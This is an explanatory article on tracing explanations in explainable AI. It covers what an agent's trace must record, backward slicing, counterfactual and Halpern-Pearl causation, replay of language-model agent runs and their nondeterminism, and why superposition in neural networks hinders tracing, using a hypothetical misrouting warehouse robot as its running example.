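# Tracing explanations: recording an agent's internal events to find the causes of faulty decisions

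## What a tracing explanation is

A tracing explanation is an account of why a robot or software agent made a particular decision, based on a record of what happened inside the agent as it decided. Engineers use it to find the part they need to change when an agent has done something wrong. Tracing explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that studies how people can understand the decisions of automated systems.

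Suppose a four-wheeled robot that has learned to drive over rough ground reaches a ledge 30 centimetres high, starts to climb, and tips over onto its back. An engineer wants to know why it tried to climb. Perhaps the depth camera measured the ledge as 12 centimetres, a height at which climbing would have been right. Perhaps the camera measured correctly, but the robot had learned to treat 30 centimetres as safe. Or the robot may have decided to go round, but a motor controller carried out an older command. The fall looks the same in all three cases, but the first requires recalibrating the camera, the second more training, and the third correcting the controller.

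The fall is the failure, the bad outcome people can see, and the fault is the earlier event or defect that caused it. Software engineers call the search for a fault "fault localisation". *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2025) defines this as identifying the regions of code likely to be responsible for failures. In an agent, the search may end at a recorded event or a physical component instead of a line of code.

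For this search, the engineer needs a trace, which is a time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, internal events and actions, with the links between them. A trace is not yet an explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a definition of explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility" and says that people explain an event by identifying its causes and then selecting a few of them. For the fallen robot, that could mean picking out, from thousands of entries, one wrong distance reading and the two or three steps through which it affected the wheels. These have to be decision steps, internal events that a person can state in meaningful terms and judge right or wrong, such as "the ledge is 12 centimetres high". The voltage on one wire in the camera is usually not a decision step.

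### How an agent comes to choose an action

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A programmer can write one by hand, such as "if the ledge is lower than 15 centimetres, climb; otherwise, go round". Many agents learn theirs instead. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward. *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, 2023) describes this as acquiring new skills by exploring an environment. The robot might gain reward for each metre of progress and lose a lot for tipping over. It then develops its climbing rule over many attempts, without anyone writing it, and the rule may not exist anywhere as a sentence.

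A learned policy often takes the form of a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is one more adjustable number. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the units compute for a particular input, so they change with every camera picture. Roughly, the weights hold what the robot learned in training, and the activations hold what it computed about this ledge. Neither comes with labels such as "height" or "danger", which makes it hard to explain a trained network's decisions by tracing.

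A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A developer makes it an agent by putting it inside a program that lets it act. The program sends the model a task, and the model generates a reply that may contain a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The program executes the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop produces a log of messages, commands and results. Many models also write out reasoning before their answer. Neither the log nor the written reasoning records the computation inside the network, though both look far more like a ready-made trace than a table of activations does.

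### Sheh's five kinds of explanation

The term comes from Raymond Sheh, a roboticist then at Curtin University in Australia. In *Different XAI for Different HRI* (2017), Sheh tried to match the explanations that different users want with those that different learning methods can supply (HRI stands for human-robot interaction). He distinguished five kinds of explanation. The definitions in the table are second-hand and follow the summary in Vilone and Longo's survey of the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The examples apply these definitions to the imaginary robot at the ledge.

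| Kind | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | To inform people about concepts the system has learned | "Walls and high ledges limit where this robot can go." |
| Introspective tracing | To find the cause of a fault and its solution | "The camera returned 12 cm for a 30 cm ledge, and the climbing rule then accepted the false value." |
| Introspective informative | To explain a prediction from the reasoning process, so that people and the system work together better | "The robot is climbing because it measured the ledge as low." |
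| Post-hoc | To explain a decision without necessarily following the reasoning behind it | "The ledge lay on the shortest route, and the robot usually takes the shortest route." |
| Execution | To explain how the system carries a decision out, with the same freedom | "Forward two metres, front wheels up, full power." |

"Introspective" here means that the explanation draws on the agent's own reasoning. The informative example in the table is true, and it would be enough for someone who only wants to know what the robot is about to do. It would not help the engineer much, because it takes the measurement as given. A tracing explanation has to follow the chain of causes back to one that someone can fix.

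A tracing explanation also has to cover the alternatives that the agent rejected and why it rejected them. Vilone and Longo give the example of a robot that describes its path from one point to another and its movements along it. The description may mention the surroundings that the robot took into account, yet leave out the other paths that it considered and discarded. A passenger would not need to know about those paths. But if the robot discarded a safe detour because its map showed a wall that did not exist, the description would leave out the fault.

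The same survey describes a similar, older division between trace-based and reconstructive explanations. Trace-based explanations are meant for system designers and accurately reflect the reasoning implemented in a model. Reconstructive explanations are meant for end users and build a story from the inputs that contributed to the result. For example, when a model classifies a picture of a bird, a reconstructive explanation may mention only the bird's colour, while a trace-based one can also include the background, which the model analysed but which did not affect the outcome. Expert systems, programs that reason with hand-written if-then rules, provided early traces of this sort.

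*Why did you do that?* (Sheh, 2017) describes decision trees as a learning method "particularly well suited" to supplying such explanations, and illustrates this with a robot learning to drive over rough terrain, in simulation and in reality. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is the ledge lower than 15 centimetres?", that ends in a decision. The tests along the branch the robot followed are already decision steps, so recording them gives a readable trace with little extra work.

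### Source, depth and scope

Sheh later reworked his categories with Isaac Monteath in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), which replaces the single list with three separate properties of an explanation. Although the paper appeared online in February 2026, its newest references are from 2018, and its remarks on neural networks describe the methods of that period.

An explanation's source is where its information came from. The explanation is introspective if the information came from the same process that produced the decision and kept its symbolic meaning on the way. Sheh and Monteath call it "post-hoc rationalisation" if the information came from another module or from an observer who saw the system only from outside. They treat these as the ends of a continuum. An explanation that uses some of a neural network's intermediate results lies between the two, because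 it is not guaranteed to come from the exact operation that generated the decision.

Depth is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation describes only how the finished model used the features of the present case. The weaker version just names the features that mattered, as in "height mattered most" or a saliency map that highlights the important parts of a picture. The stronger version explains how the system used them, as in "a height under 15 centimetres leads to climbing". A model explanation adds where the rule came from, for instance that every training run took place on dry concrete.

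Sheh and Monteath think researchers have largely neglected model explanations, which they argue can help people fix faulty systems. If an autonomous military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will want to know which features of the image caused the error. They will also want to know what in the training led to it, because that may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake and how to fix it.

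The remaining property, scope, separates explanations of a specific decision or group of decisions (justification) from explanations of what the system would do more generally (teaching). One of the paper's examples of a teaching question is "How far would I need to move this attribute to change your decision?"

In these terms, a tracing explanation is introspective in source and a justification in scope. It must go deeper than a list of important features, and if the fault lies in the training, it also needs model depth. Sheh and Monteath ask for something close to this in forensic and compliance work, such as inquiries into self-driving cars.

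They also claim that decision trees and similar rule-based methods can yield explanations of every type in the scheme, but they note a limit. An ordinary decision tree tests one quantity at a time. If the right boundary between two classes is the diagonal line *y* = *x*, the tree can only approximate it with a staircase of small if-then rules, and a person learns no more from those rules than from the weights of a neural network. So a system can follow explicit rules from input to decision without those rules helping a person understand the decision.

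### Why a repair needs the real decision process

Sheh and Monteath begin by comparing explanation to curve fitting. Infinitely many functions pass through a single data point, and infinitely many explanations fit a single decision. More decisions rule out some explanations but still leave several possible, even though only one matches the process that actually ran.

Suppose the robot has learned to climb pale ledges, and in every test the low ledges were pale concrete and the high ones dark stone. An observer concludes that the robot climbs low ledges, which also fits every run. Then the robot tries to climb a high ledge of pale concrete and tips over. An engineer who believes the observer's account will suspect the height measurement and replace the camera, and the robot will fall again at the next high, pale ledge.

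A post-hoc explanation is made afterwards to fit the behaviour and need not follow the process behind it. Sheh and Monteath write that it may explain what people observed and still have "limited relevance to the underlying decision or fault". In general, nobody can know where it departs from the system without probing further cases, and an end user may be unable to tell it from an introspective explanation. *Explaining Explaining* (2024) criticises XAI research for concentrating on rationales generated after the fact, which are not necessarily the actual reasons for a prediction.

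This argument is based on logic, with no experiment behind it, and post-hoc explanations can still be useful for debugging. Sheh and Monteath acknowledge that saliency maps help to detect when someone has doctored an image to fool a classifier. The argument does imply that an engineer shouldn't accept a post-hoc account just because it sounds right. The engineer can instead treat it as a hypothesis and test it, say by painting a high ledge a different colour.

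Researchers disagree about how much an explanation's source matters when the goal is not repair. Sheh and Monteath see no need for introspection when a service robot explains itself to a puzzled user, and suggest that an explanation the user will readily accept may serve better than the true one. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz call constructed rationalisations of this kind "highly problematic" for social robots that share spaces with people. The engineer at the ledge needs the true explanation, because one that is merely plausible will not help fix the robot.

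Recording everything the machine did does not solve the problem. Any program on a deterministic computer could save its whole memory at every instruction, and a neural network's operators could print all its weights and activations. The result, an execution dump, is complete but not organised into steps a person can read. (Sheh and Monteath use the word "Execution" for these dumps, whereas Vilone and Longo's summary of the 2017 scheme applies it to a robot's account of its movements. The later usage, for dumps, is Sheh's own.) For all but trivial problems, Sheh and Monteath judge such dumps neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. A modest network with a million weights performs about a million multiplications per decision, so a robot that decides ten times a second performs about 600 million in a minute.

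Even logs made of words and commands can be hard to understand. Joshi (2026) says the raw traces of language-model agents that write software are challenging to interpret "even for experienced developers".

Finding the fault is also only part of the repair. Sometimes retraining the system on the cases it got wrong is enough. Sheh and Monteath note that in other cases, people may need proof that all similar errors are gone and that the system still gets right what it got right before. They leave the question of how "repairable" different systems are to future work.

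The evidence on tracing explanations comes from theory, agents built to be traced, controlled experiments, benchmarks on agent logs, laboratory studies of network internals, tests of written reasoning, and investigations of real failures. These sources are relevant to different claims. For example, a benchmark can measure how often a method picks the right step out of a log, while an accident investigation can show what people could establish from one surviving record.

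## What a complete trace must record

What a trace must contain depends on what an engineer will want to know after a failure. For example, a warehouse robot carries crates from a conveyor belt to the loading docks. It photographs each crate's label, reads the dock number and drives to that dock. One day it unloads a crate marked "Dock 8" at Dock 3. The trace of that delivery has 12 events.

| No. | Event | Depended on |
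|---|---|---|
| 1 | The camera photographs the crate's label | – |
| 2 | The label network reads the photograph as "Dock 3" | 1 |
| 3 | The scale weighs the crate at 14 kg | – |
| 4 | The speed controller sets a limit of 1.5 m/s | 3 |
| 5 | The planner sets the destination to Dock 3 | 2 |
| 6 | The battery monitor reports 81% charge | – |
| 7 | The planner picks the east aisle over the west aisle | 5, 6 |
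| 8 | The laser scanner detects a person ahead | 7 |
| 9 | The robot stops | 8 |
| 10 | The path clears and the robot drives on | 9 |
| 11 | The robot unloads the crate at Dock 3 | 5 for the place; 4, 7 and 10 for the time |
| 12 | The robot reports the delivery as complete | 11 |

This is enough to retell the delivery but not to investigate it. Event 2 looks wrong, and the engineer will have more questions about it.

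| What to record | Question it answers | Entry for event 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What did the component work on? | The photograph from event 1 |
| State before | What was already in the robot's memory? | Crate 417 on board, no dock number |
| Component and version | Which part acted, and is it still the same today? | Label network, version 100 |
| Alternatives and scores | What else was possible, and how close was it? | Dock 3: 0.52; Dock 8: 0.48 |
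| Choice | What came out? | "Dock 3" |
| State after | What did the event change? | Crate 417 now has the dock number 3 |
| Earlier events | Where did the input come from? | Event 1 |
| Random seed | Can someone repeat the event exactly? | None, because the network always returns the answer with the highest score |

A random seed is the number a program uses to compute a series of seemingly random numbers. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the series. The label network makes no random choices, but many language models pick their next word partly at random.

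A complete trace must record each component's version because the component may have changed by the time anyone investigates. A developer who uses a cloud-hosted model may not notice the change, because providers may silently put a new model behind an old name (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026).

Recording the state both before and after each event lets the engineer check the record for gaps, because the state after one event should be the state before the next. If the dock number is 8 after event 2 and 3 before event 5, some program changed it in between and left no entry.

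Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, express the same idea as a formula:

*S*ᵣ₊₁ = Update(*S*ᵣ, *Y*ᵣ, *A*ᵣ, *O*ᵣ)

Here *S*ᵣ is the agent's state at round *r*, *Y*ᵣ is the text the model produced, *A*ᵣ is the action the surrounding program read from that text, and *O*ᵣ is the result that came back. If all four are recorded, anyone who has the update program can recompute the next state and compare it with the recorded one. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes a similar test for a whole run. The tester starts from the saved initial state, applies the recorded events in order, and checks that the hash of the final state (a short fingerprint computed from the data) matches the original. A trace can pass this test and still lack the rejected alternatives, because they don't affect the state. The engineer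 needs them to see how close the decision was.

### The history of a learned policy

The version number of a trained network leads only to a file of weights. To find out how the weights came about, the engineer also needs a record of the training. In its simplest form, each training update is

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* · *g*(*w*ₜ, *B*ₜ)

where *w*ₜ stands for the weights after *t* updates, *B*ₜ for the batch of examples in the next update, *g* for the rate at which the error on those examples rises with each weight, and *η* for a small step size. The record therefore has to hold the starting weights, the batches in their order, the step size, the training program and its random seeds. For a reinforcement-learning agent, it also has to hold the actions the agent tried and the rewards it received.

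Suppose the label network trains every night on photographs that the warehouse staff have labelled by hand, and the company keeps all 100 versions. The engineer can give the photograph from event 1 to older versions and look for the last one that read it as "Dock 8". If the network went wrong on one night and stayed wrong, seven tests are enough to find that night, because each test halves the range. The engineer can then examine that night's batch. Working out which photographs in the batch caused the error is harder, and most methods for doing so come from laboratory research.

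Repeating the training exactly is also difficult, because small numerical differences can build up over many updates. Still, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers have achieved fully reproducible reinforcement-learning training.

### Explainable agency and state snapshots

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, started from the needs of people who give an agent a task and want an account of it afterwards. One of their examples is a military robot that plans and carries out a mission, then reports to a human supervisor and answers questions. They require four abilities of such an agent:

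- It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives, its reasons, and what it expected from each option.
- It can report what it did at different levels of detail, and relate its actions to its goals and plans.
- It can explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and discuss what it would have done in other situations.
- It can present all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

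To support these abilities, the agent needs an "episodic memory". This memory records the states, actions and values the agent considered while planning, and its reasons for preferring one alternative to another. It also records how the agent carried out the plan and any anomalies that made it change the plan.

Much of this matches the list for event 2, but Langley and colleagues also want reasons and expectations. An engineer can use the expectations to find faults by looking for the first event that did not turn out as expected. But their list omits component versions, random seeds and training history, which an engineer needs to repair the robot, even if a supervisor at a debriefing can do without them.

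Langley and colleagues also assume an agent that searches through possible plans, so that alternatives and reasons exist as separate items that a program can save. They knew of no system that met all four requirements, and said that the recent emphasis on statistical learning had made explanation harder.

*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes saving a snapshot of a language-model agent's memory and environment at each step, so that after a failure operators can restore the agent to an earlier state, resolve the problem and continue from there. The survey also recommends recording data from inside the model, such as the scores of candidate tokens (the words or word fragments the model chooses from). This requires access to the model's internals, which developers have if they run an open model themselves. The survey's comparison of 17 monitoring tools covers metrics,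 logs and traces but has no column for snapshots.

Snapshots record the states before and after an event, but not how the agent got from one to the other. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging more of that path: the full context sent to the model, the model's output, the action read from that output, the tool call and its result, any checks, retries and guardrail decisions, and the state update.

### Backward slicing

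Even 12 events are more than the engineer needs, and a real trace may have thousands. Backward slicing reduces a trace to the events that could have affected one particular value. For the warehouse robot, it works like this:

1. Pick the value that was wrong. Here it is the place where the robot unloaded the crate, in event 11.
2. Look up the events on which that value directly depended. The place came from event 5.
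3. Do the same for each event found. Event 5 depended on event 2, and event 2 on event 1.
4. Stop at events that depended on nothing earlier in the trace, such as event 1.
5. Discard the rest.

This leaves events 1, 2, 5 and 11. The result depends on the starting value. If the complaint had been that the crate arrived late, the slice would have started from the time of event 11 and kept everything except event 12.

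The links have to include both data and control dependencies. In a data dependency, one event uses a value that another produced, as when the planner uses the dock number. In a control dependency, one event determines whether another happens, as when the detection of a person makes the robot stop. If the program doesn't save a link, the slice ends too early. Without the link between events 2 and 5, for example, the engineer would never get to the label network.

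Language-model agents have the opposite problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines the state from which such an agent decides as its instructions, tool descriptions and full message history. If every decision uses the whole history, every step depends on all earlier ones, and slicing the trace by whole steps removes very little.

### What counts as a cause

Slicing finds events that could have mattered. To decide which of them did, the usual test is counterfactual: an event caused the failure if, had the event been different, the failure would not have occurred. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. Wang and colleagues quote a version for agents. Let *σ* be the recorded run, let *f*(*σ*) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *g*(*σ*, *i*) be the run with step *i* corrected. Step *i* is then the faulty one if

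*f*(*σ*) = 0 and *f*(*g*(*σ*, *i*)) = 1.

They find this definition too limited, partly because the fault may lie in the instructions that people wrote before the run began.

The definition also picks out too many steps. Changing event 2, 5 or 11 from Dock 3 to Dock 8 would have put the crate in the right place, so all three meet the definition. The engineer still has to judge which step went wrong given its input. The planner was right to use the dock number it received. The fault is in the label network, which returned "Dock 3" for a photograph in which a person can read "Dock 8".

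When there are two faults, the but-for test can miss both. Suppose Dock 8 was closed last month, and someone added a rule that sends all its crates to Dock 3 and then forgot to remove it. On the morning of the failure, the network misreads the label as "Dock 3", so the rule does not apply to this crate. If the network had read the label correctly, the rule would have sent the crate to Dock 3 anyway, so the misreading fails the but-for test. The rule fails it too, because the misread crate would have gone to Dock 3 without it. According to the test, neither fault caused the wrong delivery.

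Philosophers illustrate this problem with a story, retold in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. People want to say that her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later if she hadn't thrown.

Halpern and Pearl proposed a solution in *Causes and Explanations* (2001), revised it in 2005 after a counterexample, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The 2015 version allows the investigator to hold other facts at the values they actually had while changing the suspected cause. For the warehouse, let

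- *M* = 1 if the network misreads the label,
- *R* = 1 if the forgotten rule is in force,
- *D* = 1 if the rule diverts this crate, which happens when *R* = 1 and *M* = 0,
- *F* = 1 if the crate ends up at Dock 3, which happens when *M* = 1 or *D* = 1.

On the morning of the failure, *M* = 1, *R* = 1, *D* = 0 and *F* = 1. Changing *M* to 0 makes *D* = 1, which keeps *F* at 1, so the but-for test fails. But the rule did not actually divert the crate. If the investigator holds *D* at its real value of 0, changing *M* to 0 gives *F* = 0, so the misreading is a cause. The same method does not show that the rule is a cause. Changing *R* to 0 leaves *F* at 1 whichever other facts the investigator holds fixed, because the network misread the label.

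In general, *X* = *x* is a cause of the failure *F* if both occurred and there are other variables *W*, with actual values *w*, such that

[*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] not *F*

for some other value *x*′. The arrow means "set to". *X* may be a combination of several facts, and in that case no smaller part of it may meet the condition. The versions of 2001 and 2005 also allowed *W* to take values it never had, as in "suppose Billy had not thrown". They needed an extra condition so that Billy's throw did not count as a cause too.

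The answer depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern discusses a forest fire that either a dropped match or a lightning strike could have started alone. The 2015 definition treats the two together as the cause and each one only as part of it. Without *D*, the warehouse case has the same structure, because nothing distinguishes the fault that acted from the one that did not. So a trace should also record rules that the agent checked but did not apply. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition of cause is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful.

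The engineer has to repair both faults. The forgotten rule did not cause this failure, but it will cause the next one as soon as the network reads a "Dock 8" label correctly.

### Replay with one change

Engineers rarely have equations for a whole agent, but they can run it again with one thing altered. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a system called SymTrace that does this for teams of language-model agents. For each run, it saves a bundle

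*S* = ⟨*T*, *s*₀, *c*, *G*, *O*, *R*⟩

which consists of the task, the initial state, the configuration, a graph of which events depended on which, the order of events, and the recorded results of all model and tool calls. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents from the initial state. Each time they call a model or a tool, it checks that the call matches the record and returns the recorded result. If a call does not match, the replay ends. At the chosen event, SymTrace makes the change, and from then on the agents use live models and tools.

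The warehouse engineer first replays the delivery unchanged to make sure that the crate ends up at Dock 3 again. The engineer then replaces the label in event 2 with "Dock 8" and lets the rest run. The planner now sets the destination to Dock 8, and the robot unloads the crate there, which confirms that the misreading caused the failure. If the forgotten rule had been in force, the crate would still have gone to Dock 3, and the engineer would also have had to block the diversion (the practical equivalent of holding *D* at 0).

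The second half of this replay would normally take place in a simulator. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* notes that such an experiment in a physical setting usually starts from a digital representation of what people observed. It also warns that changing one factor does not by itself prove that the factor was the cause. Investigators still have to state their assumptions, repeat the run, and consider what else could have differed.

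Repetition matters most when the agent makes random choices. If the label network sampled its answer according to its scores, it would read "Dock 8" in 48% of reruns without any repair, so one correct delivery after retraining would be weak evidence that the retraining worked. Shah's program therefore runs the agent many times from the chosen step and compares how often the outcome is bad. It can sample the decision again, force a different one, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model.

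Resampling a decision makes the agent redo all later decisions too, so an early step that had nothing to do with the failure can seem to matter. Shah addresses this by picking the last step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference to the outcome.

Some failures occur only when two steps both go wrong, and testing one step at a time gives misleading answers about them. Suppose each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides again. If the agent remakes both decisions, the failure occurs in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of runs. If one step stays as it was in the failed run, the failure rate is 30%, and if both stay, it is 100%. Keeping the first step therefore adds 21 points if the agent remakes the second decision, and 70 points if the second step is also kept. The average is 45.5 points for each step, so together they account for the full 91-point rise from 9% to 100%.

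This way of dividing responsibility is the Shapley value, from game theory. In a test with matching numbers, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. The test used a small artificial model with a known cause, and Shah did not cover real tools with side effects, such as payments.

### When the model or the world does not repeat itself

Replay works only if the agent does the same thing again under the same conditions, and language models often do not. A model scores every possible next token, and the program around it usually picks one at random, favoring high scores. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the program always pick the top-scoring token, so in theory the model produces the same text every time.

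Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models in 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in the batch size, the number of requests processed together. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary.

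The differences came from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the set-up affects the order in which the processors add. This matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one run, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that word on. A shift of that size would also reverse 0.52 and 0.48, although a small label network that uses 32-bit numbers should vary much less.

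Users of a commercial service cannot control the batch size, which depends on how many others are using it at the time. According to a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), this varying load is the main reason nearly all such services give unrepeatable answers. Recording the random seed does not solve the problem, because the scores themselves change.

People who run their own model can make it produce the same output every time it gets the same input, though this slows it down somewhat. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that does the extra work only for requests that need it. When one request in 11 needed it, the system ran within 3% of normal speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem".

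A tracer can store the model's outputs and feed them back in during a replay, as SymTrace does. This keeps the run the same up to the point where something is changed, but the rest can still vary. Luan and colleagues tested 536 failed runs with the temperature at zero. The same failure came back 68% of the time when they reran the whole task, and 81% of the time when they used SymTrace. In about one SymTrace replay in five, then, the failure disappeared without any repair, so a single successful run after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

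The world may also have changed by the time of the replay. A web page may have new text, or a customer may have cancelled the order. *Chronicle* (2026) lets developers choose which parts of an agent run new code and which get their results from the record, so that a past failure becomes a permanent test. This works as long as the record contains the results the agent requests. After a change, the agent may do something it never did in the original run. If the robot now heads for Dock 8, for example, the trace contains no laser scans from that route.

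Even a saved copy of the whole environment may not behave the same way twice. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which studies agents that write software, ran each candidate task's tests three times and discarded the 6.8% of tasks with inconsistent results.

### Storage, privacy and the reader's time

A complete record of everything the agent senses would be too large to keep. If the warehouse robot takes ten 2-megabyte pictures a second, it produces 72 gigabytes an hour. Keeping only one label photograph per crate, at 1,000 crates a day, reduces that to 2 gigabytes a day. Wang and colleagues list the volume of data as an open problem for language-model agents, particularly when developers add snapshots and data from inside the model.

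A sensible compromise is to record the values that can't be recomputed later, such as sensor readings, tool results, random seeds and component versions. Engineers can recompute many other values by replay, provided the component that produced them still exists and gives the same output for the same input. Neither is certain with a rented model, so the trace should record its outputs from the start, along with its scores if the provider reveals them.

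Keeping full detail for only the last few minutes also saves space, but it works only if someone notices the failure within that time. People might not notice the crate at Dock 3 until it reaches the wrong customer two days later.

Details that help the engineer can also harm other people. Label photographs may show customers' names and workers' faces, and a support agent's message history may contain account details. The company can crop the photographs to the dock number, restrict access and delete old records, within the limits of any law that requires it to keep logs. Removing names from a saved conversation is riskier for the investigation. The agent may behave differently with the altered text, or a strict system like SymTrace may stop because the call no longer matches the recorded one.

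A complete record can also be too much to read. For *AgentLens* (2024), Lu, Pan and colleagues asked four developers and four other users to explore a simulation with 25 language-model agents. The participants found the amount of information overwhelming. They wanted summaries when studying long-term relationships and full detail when studying how an agent did one task. Lu and colleagues responded with a program that groups raw events into behaviours, summarises them at several levels and traces possible causal links between them.

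Langley and colleagues also asked for accounts at several levels of detail. This suggests keeping a detailed record and giving people a short version that they can expand. Software can also help choose what to test. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) presents a method for predicting which events are worth replaying.

### Where the warehouse trace ends

The engineer has used slicing and replay to reach event 2, and the record of that event contains everything on the list above. The scores show that the network was close to the right answer, so the engineer could already make the robot call for help whenever the top two scores are less than 0.2 apart.

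But the trace doesn't show why "Dock 3" scored 0.52 and "Dock 8" only 0.48. A packing strap may have covered the left edge of the 8, or the training photographs may have included very few 8s. The engineer can test whether the strap mattered by editing it out of the photograph and running the network again, but that wouldn't show how the network processed it. The engineer could also save all the activations for event 2, but that would only add an execution dump to the trace.

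## Why a trained network does not supply decision steps

The activations for event 2 have no names such as "strap" or "missing left edge". In a hand-written program, a programmer has to name a variable to use it. Training only adjusts weights until the answers are correct, and nothing in that procedure makes it more likely that the network will keep each idea in one place.

### One photograph in a small network

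Suppose the middle layer of the label network has just three units, *A*, *B* and *C*. The layers before it supply four signals, which are 1 if something is present in the photograph and 0 if it is not: *e* for an 8, *t* for a 3, *s* for a strap and *r* for a rip in the label. (In a real network, these signals would have no names either.) Training has produced weights that give

*A* = *e* + *t* − *s* − *r*

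*B* = *e* − *t* + *s* − *r*

*C* = *e* − *t* − *s* + *r*

The last layer uses the same pluses and minuses to recover the four signals from these three numbers. Its score for an 8 is *A* + *B* + *C*, for a 3 it is *A* − *B* − *C*, for a strap −*A* + *B* − *C*, and for a rip −*A* − *B* + *C*. Negative scores become zero.

| Photograph | *A* | *B* | *C* | Score for 8 | Score for 3 | Score for strap | Score for rip |
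|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 with a strap | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 with a strap and a rip | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the clean 8, each unit contributes a third of the winning score, but none is necessary for the result. If the engineer sets *A* to zero and reruns the last layer, the score drops from 3 to 2 and the network still outputs an 8. The same happens if the engineer zeroes *B* or *C* instead, so a but-for test on single units would find no cause.

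Unit *A* also has the value 1 for the clean 3, and it responds to straps and rips as well, so the engineer can't tell from its value alone which number was on the label. The network represents "8" only as a pattern across all three units. When a strap covers part of the 8, the 8 raises *A* and *C* by 1 each and the strap lowers them by the same amount, so both are zero and look idle.

A unit, or neuron, is "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers can tie to a meaning. A network holds its features in superposition when it has more features than units.

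The small network can fit four features into three units because the features rarely all occur together. Each additional feature present lowers the scores of the others, from 3 to 2 to 1. If all four were present, *A*, *B* and *C* would be zero, as they are for a blank wall.

A direction is a fixed way of adding up activations, such as *A* + *B* + *C*. A layer with *d* units has only *d* directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, so that features along them do not interfere. But the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *d*, so larger layers have many more of them. According to the superposition hypothesis, as described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models use these directions to encode far more features than they have dimensions.

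Much of this account goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of networks small enough to examine completely. The paper also lists signs of superposition in real models, such as extremely polysemantic neurons in the early layers of language models. The researchers expected superposition to carry over from small networks to real ones, but were much less certain that the geometric patterns formed by the features would.

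Some features may still get their own unit. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes small models that gave separate dimensions to the features that did most to reduce the error, made less important features share dimensions, and left some out altogether. Rare features are the most likely to share, since they are seldom active at the same time. This makes faults harder to trace, because failures often involve rare conditions, such as a strap in exactly the wrong place.

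Mixed units can also result from the random weights with which training starts, even if there are more units than features, so superposition is not their only cause. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) therefore treats polysemantic neurons and superposition as related but separate, and questions whether a feature is always a single direction.

### Recording all the activations

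Lack of storage is not what prevents a trace of a large network. Take a language model with 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes per token:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB per token

For an agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens, this adds up to 131 GB, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The recording leaves out the intermediate results inside each layer, but anyone who has the weights can recompute them.

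The network's activity is hard to read because a single token comes with 655,360 numbers, none of them labeled as a decision step. A person reading one number per second without a break would need about seven and a half days to get through them.

The methods that work on the warehouse trace don't help much here. Backward slicing removes almost nothing, because each number in a layer normally depends on all the numbers in the layer before it, and in a language model on those of earlier tokens too. Replay with one change is possible, since a program can overwrite any activation and recompute the rest. But an engineer would have to try 655,360 changes per token, and perhaps none of them would change the answer, as with *A*, *B* and *C*. The engineer would then have to try about 215 billion pairs of changes.

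### Readable rules about the wrong quantities

Even a model made of readable rules can lack useful decision steps. Suppose the warehouse robot has to judge whether a crate of width *y* is too wide for a gap of width *x* between two shelves, with both widths between 0 and 1 metre. The right rule is a single comparison, *y* > *x*, but a decision tree has to replace it with the staircase of rules that Sheh and Monteath describe.

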